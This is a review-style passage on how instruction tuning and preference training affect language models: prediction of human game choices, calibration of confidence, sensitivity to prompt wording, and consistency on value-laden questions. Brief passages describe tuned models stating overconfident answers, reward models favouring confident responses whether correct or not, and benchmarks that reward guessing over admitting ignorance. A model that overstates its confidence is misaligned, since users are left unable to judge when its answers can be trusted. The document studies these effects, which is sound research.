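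In the main comparison, base models received plain text and tuned models received their chat template. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the format, the researchers also tested both kinds of model in both formats. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the template, so most of the difference must come from the weights. The base models did need a prompt that ended with the opening of a data record for the decision. When a plain ending such as "Answer:" replaced it, the share of probability that base models gave to the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%, which made the comparison impossible.

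The ratio of 9.7 to 1 also depends on which comparisons were counted. The 120 pairs and four families of games gave 480 possible comparisons, of which Shapira and colleagues kept 235. They kept a comparison only if both models gave the decision words at least 80% of the probability on average and at least one model reached a correlation of 0.3. In negotiation, only 26 of the 120 pairs passed both filters. The filters are reasonable, since comparing two useless predictors reveals little, but they make the result look more lopsided. Without them, base models won 380 to 100, or 3.8 to 1. The comparisons are also less independent than the paper's significance tests assume, because some pairs share a model and 97 of the 235 comparisons involve Qwen models.

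Finally, correlation doesn't measure whether the probabilities are at the right level. Suppose 60% of people accept one offer and 40% accept another. A model that gives probabilities of 90% and 80% scores the same as one that gives 60% and 40%. The experiment therefore shows that base models' probabilities rise and fall with people's choices more closely than tuned models' do, but not that 70% of people accept an offer when a base model gives a probability of 70%. The relation was weak even for base models, since no model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation.

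### Whether tuned models predict approved behaviour

Shapira and colleagues attribute the results to what raters reward. Raters favour responses that are cooperative, fair and socially acceptable, so tuned models learn to predict how people should behave. In long games people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, which raters would not endorse. A single round leaves less room for such behaviour, and the choice raters approve of is often also the common one.

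The reversals rule out the explanation that tuning merely damaged the models, because damaged models should have done worse everywhere. A pure sharpening of probabilities does not fit well either. The correlation with people's decisions in bargaining was 0.35 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and −0.36 for the tuned version. The tuned model tended to give acceptance a higher probability where people refused, which sharpening alone would be unlikely to produce.

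The evidence that tuned models predict approved behaviour is weaker. The researchers compared the models' predictions for one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.62. But the equilibrium is what a self-interested player should do, which may differ greatly from what raters approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. The paper uses "normative" for both this textbook rationality and socially approved behaviour, but the experiment measured only the first. Showing that tuned models predict approved behaviour would require asking raters which choices they approve of in these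 games.

Other explanations also fit. Textbooks discuss one-shot games at length, and tuning may strengthen textbook answers, as the researchers suggest. In later rounds, the prompt also contains the person's earlier choices, and a model trained only to continue text may be better at picking up one person's habits. A misunderstanding of the task seems less likely, because base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the system message asked for a prediction of a participant's decision.

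The researchers also connect their findings to the formula for the optimum of preference training. However, most of the tuned models had also gone through supervised tuning, so the comparison cannot show which stage caused the effect. All the people in the long games played against language models, usually without knowing it, and may have behaved differently from people playing each other. The base models' advantage grew with size, at least up to about 70 billion parameters, but only the developers can repeat the test on commercial models whose base versions are unpublished.

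### Whether the probabilities match real shares

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models' output probabilities with statistics on the US population from ten sources. They turned the statistics into questions such as "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" If a model gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, its implied share of "yes" answers is 25%. In a second version, they asked the model for the probability itself and offered ranges such as 0–5%.

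A score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the real one, and 0 means it is no better than an even split. A model that gives 35% when the true share is 25% scores about 60. On questions about one characteristic at a time, such as age, the best open models averaged 22 when the researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, and 41 when they asked the models to state the probability. With two to five characteristics, the averages were 17 and 33. On a selection of these harder questions, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46.

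Asking a model for a share works better than reading it from the answer probabilities, as in Dana's case, but neither works well. Plečko and colleagues report that instruction tuning made no substantial difference, improving some models and worsening others. This does not contradict the results from repeated games, because that study measured correlation with individual decisions, while Plečko and colleagues measured distance from population shares. It does suggest that models, at least small open ones, often have little accurate knowledge of shares for tuning to destroy.

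### Calibration

The standard test of the second meaning, confidence, is calibration. A model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is computed by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. The invented example below uses 100 questions for each model.

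| Model | Average confidence | Questions | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 50 | 29 (58%) | 2 points |
| Base | 90% | 50 | 46 (92%) | 2 points |
| Tuned | 80% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 20 points |
| Tuned | 95% | 80 | 68 (85%) | 10 points |

The base model's calibration error is 2 points and the tuned model's is 12, although the tuned model answers 80 questions correctly and the base model 75. A low calibration error does not by itself make confidence informative. A model that was 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help identify the wrong answers.

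In practice, the gap between probability and accuracy can be much larger. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-3.5 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96 on questions for the US medical licensing exam, it was right only 55% of the time. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time at the same probability.

The best-known early comparison of a model before and after tuning is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the finding as showing that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Later studies of open models found the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on the MMLU exam questions. The average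 calibration error over all answer options was 6.2 points for base models, 19.3 for tuned models with plain text, and 22.0 for tuned models with the chat template. Accuracy was 68%, 72% and 73%, respectively. The total increase in calibration error ranged from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for the smallest Gemma model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports increases of about 25 points for Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama 3.1 8B on 22,267 factual questions, and says that base models rarely made errors with high confidence.

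With longer answers, the probability of a single token is not enough to measure a model's confidence, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many tuned models were overconfident.

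One explanation starts from the training loss. If a base model gives a probability of 0.7 to answers that are right only 60% of the time, and each has one alternative, its average loss is 1.00 bits. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.97 bits, and pretraining should find such easy improvements. A reward for correct answers instead pushes the model towards certainty, even when the answer remains doubtful. A model that gives the likelier answer 60% of the time is right in 52% of samples (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives it is right in 60%.

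This predicts that supervised tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, should harm calibration less than preference training does. In one family of Mistral models, the version trained with DPO was indeed much worse calibrated than both the base model and the version with only supervised tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports that supervised tuning restored calibrated confidence in a small Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The supervised tuning data included tasks in which the model evaluated answers, so ordinary instruction data might not have the same effect. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes of poor calibration. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data, which may explain some of the disagreement.

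Reasoning before answering can also make a model poorly calibrated, even without tuning. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason before answering mathematics problems, the models became *under*confident. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. The researchers suggest that calibration requires a model to predict its own mix of answers before it starts writing, which it usually can't do if it hasn't yet worked out the solution.

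### Saying "probably" every time

Counting samples treats the third meaning as if it were the second, which does not suit an assistant. Suppose users ask whether a claim is true, and the model's evidence makes it 80% likely. A model with perfectly calibrated samples would say "yes" to four users out of five and "no" to the fifth, and none of them would learn of the doubt. Saying "probably yes" to all five is better. The model then gives nearly all its probability to one response and expresses its confidence in the wording. A test that counted "probably yes" as "yes" would record a confidence of 100% and classify the model as overconfident.

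Not every loss of calibration is a fault, since developers who want reliable answers should expect sampling frequencies to stop matching confidence. But this excuses tuned models only if they say "probably" when they should, and their training does not always encourage it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites Kalai and colleagues (2025), who note that most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Leng and colleagues (2025), whom Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. The instructions given to raters can also have the opposite effect, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging shows.

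Earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence makes up for the loss. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that it tended to be too high. In their own experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took each exam question's four options in turn, presented each as the answer, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the six pairs of models.

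| How the model expressed confidence | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| A percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

Tuned models did worse than base models with every method, and stated percentages were much worse than the tuned models' token probabilities, which had an error of 22.0 points. The test is harsh because three of the four options are wrong and the four separate percentages, unlike token probabilities, do not have to add up to 100. It also does not show how well a model rates only the answer it would have chosen, which is what users normally want to know. Still, users have little reason to trust a model's percentages if it gives high ones to several incompatible answers.

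A tuned model's confidence in an answer depends partly on who appears to have given it. When the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's message, tuned models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in it, depending on the method. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy should instead make a model more confident in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give.

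One recommendation is to copy a model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be correct. On the exam questions, this reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points without further training. The models remained overconfident, since their confidence in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243% on average.

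## Whether rewording a prompt changes the answer

Tuned models are less confident in an answer when it appears in a user message rather than in the assistant's turn. Rewording a request can have similar effects. Two people who want the same thing rarely phrase it identically, so an assistant is dependable only if it treats their requests alike. Tuning on many phrasings might make a model respond to the task whatever the wording, but it might also make good answers depend on the phrasings in the training data.

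### What counts as the same request

A paraphrase changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning, as when "What causes hiccups?" becomes "Why do people get hiccups?" A format change keeps the words but alters details such as capitalization, line breaks or the labels on answer options. A change of meaning, such as asking "What stops hiccups?" instead, affects which responses are correct.

Real prompts often fall between these categories. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, used one instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query and another to judge whether it does so "directly and substantially". A passage that partly answers the query could pass under the first and fail under the second, even though the second looks like a paraphrase of the first.

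Adding the line "Answer the question by replying A, B, C or D" is a borderline case among format changes. It leaves the question unchanged but rules out a response in full sentences. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) treat twelve prompts as equivalent, though only some of them include this line.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also treats some rewritings that add hedges such as "roughly" as equivalent. Asking for roughly 200 words instead of 200 changes the meaning, but any response that met the original request would still meet the new one. Studies that define equivalence differently will report different amounts of sensitivity to wording, even for the same model.

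### Three measures

Researchers usually score a model on the same questions under several wordings and summarize how much the scores differ. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically are from their average. The gap between the best and worst wording measures how much a user could lose through an unlucky choice. This gap can grow but not shrink as researchers add wordings, so gaps from studies with 10 and 100 wordings are not comparable. The share of individual answers that change reveals differences that both of these measures miss when gains on some questions offset losses on others.

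Suppose a model answers 100 questions under three wordings, always at temperature 0.

| Number of questions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Right | Right | Right |
| 15 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 15 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 15 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 15 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Every wording scores 70%, so the standard deviation and the gap are both zero. But for 45 of the 100 questions, whether the model gets the answer right depends on the wording. For a random question and two random wordings, there is a 30% chance that only one wording produces the right answer. This pairwise figure is the PromptSensiScore, which Liu and Chu take from Zhuo and colleagues (2024). It still misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

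Rewording a prompt can change the answer even when it barely changes the output distribution. At temperature 0, lowering an answer's probability from 51% to 49% can change the output, while lowering it from 95% to 55% does not. At higher temperatures, answers also vary between runs of the same prompt, and researchers have to subtract that variation to measure the effect of rewording.

Real models can behave much like the invented example. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven tuned models the questions from six tests, using twelve prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Google's Gemma 2 9B averaged 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. But when people checked its answers to 50 of the questions, they found that it got 14% of them right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a much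 harder science test, the figure was 48%. Across samples from all six tests, three answered by Gemma and three by GPT-4.1-mini, it was 27%.

Hua and colleagues take the other 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants a model's average score, but less so for someone who will ask one question once. However, the samples are small, and a single odd result among twelve templates is enough for a question to count as changed.

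### What early studies found

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied only formatting. They wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts by changing separators, spaces, capitals and the numbering of options. For example, "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE" followed by a line break. They then tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt.

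The median gap between the best and worst prompt format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Large gaps remained with bigger models, with more examples, and with the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B instead of its base model. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points in a wider search over 320 formats.

Formatting also affected which model looked better. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the result had a 14% chance of reversing by at least two points in another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A researcher who tested only one format could therefore report a significant difference in the wrong direction.

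The format sensitivity of base models makes sense, because layout is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. Instruction tuning should make this evidence less important, at least for requests like those in the training data. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested how well this carries over to new phrasings. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for the tasks in two large benchmarks, and compared these with instructions used to tune the models.

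The students' instructions lowered average scores by 2.2 to 5.6 points across five models from the Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 families. The loss varied widely by task. On MMLU exam questions it was at most 2.2 points, and T0++ lost nothing, but the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model lost 15.7 points on sorting texts into several categories. Sun and colleagues suggest that the new instructions for MMLU were closer to the old ones, and the models' internal activity supports this. Using larger Flan-T5 models, up to 11 billion parameters, did not close the gap.

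In another test, on seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 model did better with a familiar instruction for the *wrong* task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. T0++ had likewise kept its score on an inference test when the instruction was about grammar. A familiar phrase seems to have led the model to produce a short label, which it could then guess from the input. The students' instructions may also have been less clear than the published ones, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole loss.

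*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) examined how paraphrasing prompts affects the ranking of models. The study covered 20 models and 39 tasks, and paraphrases changed both the scores and the order of the models, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that a developer measuring a model's robustness average its scores over many instructions. For someone choosing a model for one product, they recommend comparing the models' scores on each one's best instruction, since the product's builders can look for that instruction and keep using it.

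### The dispute over tuning

Researchers still disagree about whether tuning makes a model less sensitive to wording. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) write that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity "largely intact". They cite two earlier studies, including *POSIX* (2024), which proposed an index of sensitivity. But Qin and colleagues (2026), as cited by Choi, found that supervised tuning and larger size go together with lower sensitivity across open models.

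Most of this evidence compares models that differ in much more than tuning. Even a comparison of one model before and after tuning can mislead if the base model can hardly do the task. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored responses by their overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B averaged only 0.051. After ordinary instruction tuning it averaged 0.479, and the gap between its best and worst templates was 0.419. A model that fails under nearly every wording gets consistently low scores, so part of a tuned model's sensitivity may come from having learned the task under some wordings and not others.

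Choi's experiment avoids some of these problems by measuring the same models before and after training on one task. The models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment measures the effect of further supervised tuning rather than the effect of tuning a base model. Each model learned to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query, using 10,000 query-passage pairs and a single instruction throughout.

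Choi trained separate copies of the model with two instructions, a short one to judge whether the passage answers the query and the strict one, under which the answer must be direct and substantial. Choi then tested them on ten other paraphrases, which GPT-5.5 drafted and Choi checked by hand. For each paraphrase, the model reordered 100 candidate passages per query by how much more likely it was to output "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten.

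The table gives each model's average score over the ten paraphrases, followed by the standard deviation. Results after tuning are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Before | After tuning, short instruction | After tuning, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.375 (0.0905) | 0.524 (0.0265) | 0.502 (0.0299) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.638 (0.0332) | 0.724 (0.0143) | 0.710 (0.0152) |
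| Qwen3-8B | 0.710 (0.0126) | 0.741 (0.0086) | 0.729 (0.0189) |

Before tuning, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. Tuning reduced the standard deviation by 67% to 71% in this model and by 54% to 57% in the 4-billion-parameter one. Higher scores do not explain the reduction, because the smallest model's standard deviation also fell relative to its average score, from 24% before tuning to 5% after tuning with the short instruction.

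The largest model was already fairly stable, and its results were less clear. Its standard deviation fell by 31% after training with the short instruction and rose by 50% with the strict one, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two instructions was distinguishable from zero (0.0103, 95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173) and had the same direction in all three training runs. A third instruction of intermediate strictness gave almost the same result as the strict one.

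Choi does not identify why the short instruction works better, but it may be because it is more similar to the test paraphrases. The plainest paraphrase, "Does the passage answer the query?", scored 0.702 with the 8-billion-parameter model before tuning, 0.727 after tuning with the short instruction, and 0.690 after tuning with the strict one. A model that has learned a strict definition of relevance may do worse when the prompt omits that definition, even as its average score improves.

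Among other models of similar size, Gemma 2 9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral 7B showed no such difference. Model size alone therefore does not determine how tuning affects sensitivity. Sadrieh cites further evidence against a simple effect of size from Cao and colleagues (2024), who found a slightly larger standard deviation across prompts in Llama-2-chat with 70 billion parameters than with 7 billion (0.156 against 0.133).

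Choi's reductions and the claim that sensitivity stays "largely intact" can both be true. Choi tested models on the task they had just been trained on, whereas the claim is about general instruction tuning, which has to carry over to tasks and phrasings outside the training data. The evidence supports only the conclusion that training a small model on one task can make its average score on that task much more stable across wordings. Choi did not measure how many individual judgements changed, so many could have reversed while the average stayed stable.

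### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity may come from the scoring method rather than from changes in the model's answers. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and record the most probable letter, without letting the model write a response. Suppose that, under one template, a model would write "The correct answer is B" and gives "The" a probability of 0.97 as the first token. C might then have a probability of 0.002 and B 0.001, so the test would record C even though the model would have written B.

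Hua and colleagues let the models write freely and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each response matched the correct answer. When scored from letter probabilities, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

The rankings of models also became more stable. The table shows how well the rankings under two templates agreed, averaged over all pairs of templates. A value of 1 means the models were in the same order under every template.

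| Test | Standard scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. Hua and colleagues report higher figures when they add three commercial models, but a stable order is easier to achieve when the models differ more in ability. Results on MATH changed little because its standard scoring program already recognizes different ways of writing the same answer. The order of the models on GPQA Diamond still varied considerably after the change of method.

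These results are strong evidence that scoring by letter probabilities can greatly exaggerate sensitivity to rewording. They do not show that little sensitivity remains, because people who checked individual answers found that many had changed. The choice of judge can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers, but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. A lenient judge is also the wrong standard for some uses, such as when a program has to read the response, because "The correct answer is B" instead of "B" may then be a failure.

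Choi's second experiment partially tests the objection. Qwen3-8B judged whether products matched a search query, again under ten wordings. In free generation, the model wrote a short response at temperature 0, and a program read the label from the start of the response. In forced choice, the program compared the probabilities of the two labels and chose the more probable one. The figures below are standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points.

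| Method | Before tuning | After tuning, first training instruction | After tuning, second training instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Forced choice | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

Tuning seems to have made the model more sensitive to rewording in free generation, but sensitivity did not rise in forced choice. If probability scoring inflated sensitivity, the rise should have appeared in forced choice instead. Badly formatted responses cannot be the cause either, since 99.8% of the free responses began with a valid label.

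This does not refute Hua and colleagues, whose main point is about models that would have answered in a form the scorer did not expect. Choi's model almost always used the expected form, so a judge had little to correct. The differences are also small, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for this task.

The result is also harder to interpret because the ten test wordings included the two training instructions, and each tuned model did best with the exact instruction it had trained on. When that instruction is left out and sensitivity to wording in free generation is recalculated from the published averages, the apparent rise becomes a fall for the model trained on the first instruction, from about 1.2 to 0.8 points, but remains a rise for the other. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording in general is therefore an advantage for one familiar wording, as in Sun and colleagues' study.

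Sclar and colleagues used probability scoring for their main results and found larger gaps when they matched the written output instead. The scoring method can evidently make sensitivity look either higher or lower, so a change in sensitivity after tuning is more convincing if it appears under more than one method.

### Training for robustness

An obvious way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several methods of doing this, starting from two Llama and two Qwen base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from different kinds of task, as in the T0 project.

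- Ordinary instruction tuning used one template per dataset.
- Shuffled training mixed examples in all templates at random.
- All-in-one-batch training put every template of an example into the same update of the weights.
- One-at-a-time training used a single template for each update and changed it between updates.
- PPCL added a penalty when two wordings of a request led to different output probabilities.
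- CoIN added a penalty that pulls together the internal representations of equivalent prompts and pushes apart those of prompts that look similar but mean different things.

Training on several templates generally beat ordinary tuning, even when ordinary tuning ran for more steps. One-at-a-time training improved the worst template's score most reliably, from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B. All-in-one-batch training narrowed the gap between templates mostly by making the best ones worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, several of the multi-template methods lowered the worst template's score.

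The more elaborate methods rarely did better than these simple schedules. CoIN strongly separated equivalent from non-equivalent prompts at the answer tokens, where its penalty applied, but this separation nearly vanished at the end of the prompt, before any answer tokens. PPCL gave the two Llama models the most consistent output probabilities on tasks like those in training, but lost that advantage on new tasks. Both methods improved what their penalties measured without making the models more robust in general.

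After every method, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. Scoring may account for part of this gap, because the main score measures overlap with a reference text, and some templates ask for different answer texts that may be harder to match word for word. A second measure, based on the probabilities of the valid answers, mostly gave the same comparison between methods.

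Sadrieh, this study's first author, used much of the same design in a master's thesis that looks at individual examples instead of averages. The thesis separates the effect of a wording that is better or worse on all questions from the effect of a wording that helps on some and hurts on others. In the three-wording example above, all the variation is of the second kind, because no wording is better overall. Searching for one best prompt cannot remove this interaction between wording and example. In Sadrieh's experiments, it accounted for 54% of the variation per example on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks.

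The thesis traces the problem to updates that partly cancel. Each template produces its own gradient, the direction in which training would move the weights. For 57% of the weights, at least two templates give gradients in opposite directions, and plain averaging loses about a fifth of the gradients' size. The 57% figure makes the conflict look larger than it is, since with several templates some disagreement is likely even when they broadly agree. Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, take the majority direction for each weight and average only the gradients that share it.

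These methods nearly halved the variation per example with little loss of accuracy, but only in models where training could change all the weights. The simpler multi-template schedules gave higher average accuracy but did not reliably reduce variation per example. The best method therefore depends on whether the user wants higher average accuracy or more consistent answers. The two studies do not independently confirm each other, and neither tested a model above 8 billion parameters.

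### A proposed mechanism

Liu and Chu try to explain why equivalent prompts lead to different probabilities at all. At each layer, the network represents the prompt so far as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The layers above turn h into the probability of the next token, y. If two wordings give hidden states h₀ and h₁ that are close together, then approximately:

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

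The gradient measures how much small changes in h change the log-probability, and the double bars stand for length. If either factor on the right is close to zero, the two wordings must give y almost the same probability.

Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and it moved pictures of the same kind closer together over much of the network. Language models moved equivalent prompts farther apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts' hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to keep the product of distance and gradient small. Within each family of models, those with a larger product also tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore.

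The difference in probability can be small even when its upper limit is large, because two hidden states can be far apart in a direction that has no effect on the answer. The approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and a distance of 70 may be too long. The separation between equivalent prompts is not necessarily a defect, because a model that did not retain the exact wording could not quote it or match its style.

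Liu and Chu's intervention gives more direct evidence. While the model processed one wording, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from an equivalent wording, then let the remaining layers run. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct letter differed between the wordings by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about 2.

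The differences between hidden states carry the effect of wording to the output. But almost any account would predict this, because a model that continues from the second wording's hidden state should give an answer closer to that wording's, and the fewer layers remain, the closer it should be. The experiment does not show why training allows the effect. Liu and Chu used models with at most 4 billion parameters and did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so we cannot tell from their account whether tuning helps.

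Of the edits Liu and Chu compared, typing errors usually moved the model's hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, while replacing words with synonyms moved it least. They attribute this to tokenization, since a misspelled word can break into quite different tokens from the correct one.

### Newer and larger models

A brief search found no 2026 measurements of how sensitive that year's frontier or reasoning models are to wording. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, states that later models remain sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools, but does not measure this sensitivity. Developers could publish such figures, but *POSIX* noted in 2024 that the documents announcing widely used models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

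Xie and colleagues tested a commercial model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus. They took 12,000 complex instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. Some variants paraphrased the instruction or changed its style, while others added ambiguity, typing errors or long passages of unrelated background. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, then scored all 132,000 responses from 1 to 100.

Instructions with higher average scores had much lower variation across their variants, and the relation accounted for 70% of the differences between instructions. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but the 100-point limit on scores explains part of it, because responses that average 97 have much less room to vary than responses that average 60. The variants also include noise and changes of meaning, so the result does not show how Qwen-plus responds to paraphrase alone.

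Xie and colleagues then built a system that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts, and report that it reduced variation by 40.7% on programming tasks. In one of their examples, "Tell me about X" becomes a request to compare and contrast X in bullet points. This is a different, narrower request that fewer responses can satisfy, so some of the added stability must come from specifying what the original prompt left open.

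## Consistency across topics, answer formats and languages

A model that gives the same answer to every wording of a question can still contradict that answer when asked another question about the same subject. It may also agree with a statement in a multiple-choice test but argue against it in an essay, or answer differently when asked in French. These changes are harder to judge than changes caused by a paraphrase, because a different answer is sometimes correct.

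### Related questions

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compares a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. Someone who finds euthanasia morally acceptable should say so however the question is phrased. But perfect agreement across related questions is not the right target, because a person may oppose euthanasia morally and still want it legal.

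We can estimate how consistent a model's answers should be from people's answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's. If most people who accept euthanasia morally also want it legal, a simulated population should show the same link. A model can closely match people's average answers and still fail to reproduce such links.

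### 8,000 questions about values

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, then paraphrase and translate them. The resulting set has 8,005 questions on 335 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Without the translations, it has 3,793 questions on 180 topics. Each answer counts as either supporting or opposing the topic.

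For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probabilities of the option letters. For open-ended ones, they asked for a paragraph of arguments, and Llama 3 70B judged which answer the paragraph favoured. They also put the controversial American questions to 165 people, of whom 84 answered related questions and 81 answered paraphrases.

The inconsistency score is the average distance between the answer distributions and a central distribution. With two possible stances, it ranges from 0 to about 0.46. The table shows the scores across related questions on controversial American topics.

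| Respondent | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Models with 34 billion or more parameters were at least as consistent as people across related questions and paraphrases. Except for Llama 2, they were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. Tuned models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. The gap was more than twofold for Llama 3 but about 17% for GPT-4o.

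Base models were more consistent than their tuned versions, except that the tuned Llama 3 was more consistent across paraphrases. The base models' consistency also varied less between topics. The tuned Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while its base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1.

The questions may explain part of this unevenness. One of the euthanasia questions asks whether legal euthanasia could be misused. A supporter of euthanasia could easily say yes, but the score counts that answer as opposition. One of the women's rights questions asks whether women should get equal pay for equal work, which leaves much less room for mixed answers. GPT-4's labels were also imperfect, since human raters called 46% of the supposedly uncontroversial question sets controversial.

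### Uncertain answers that look consistent

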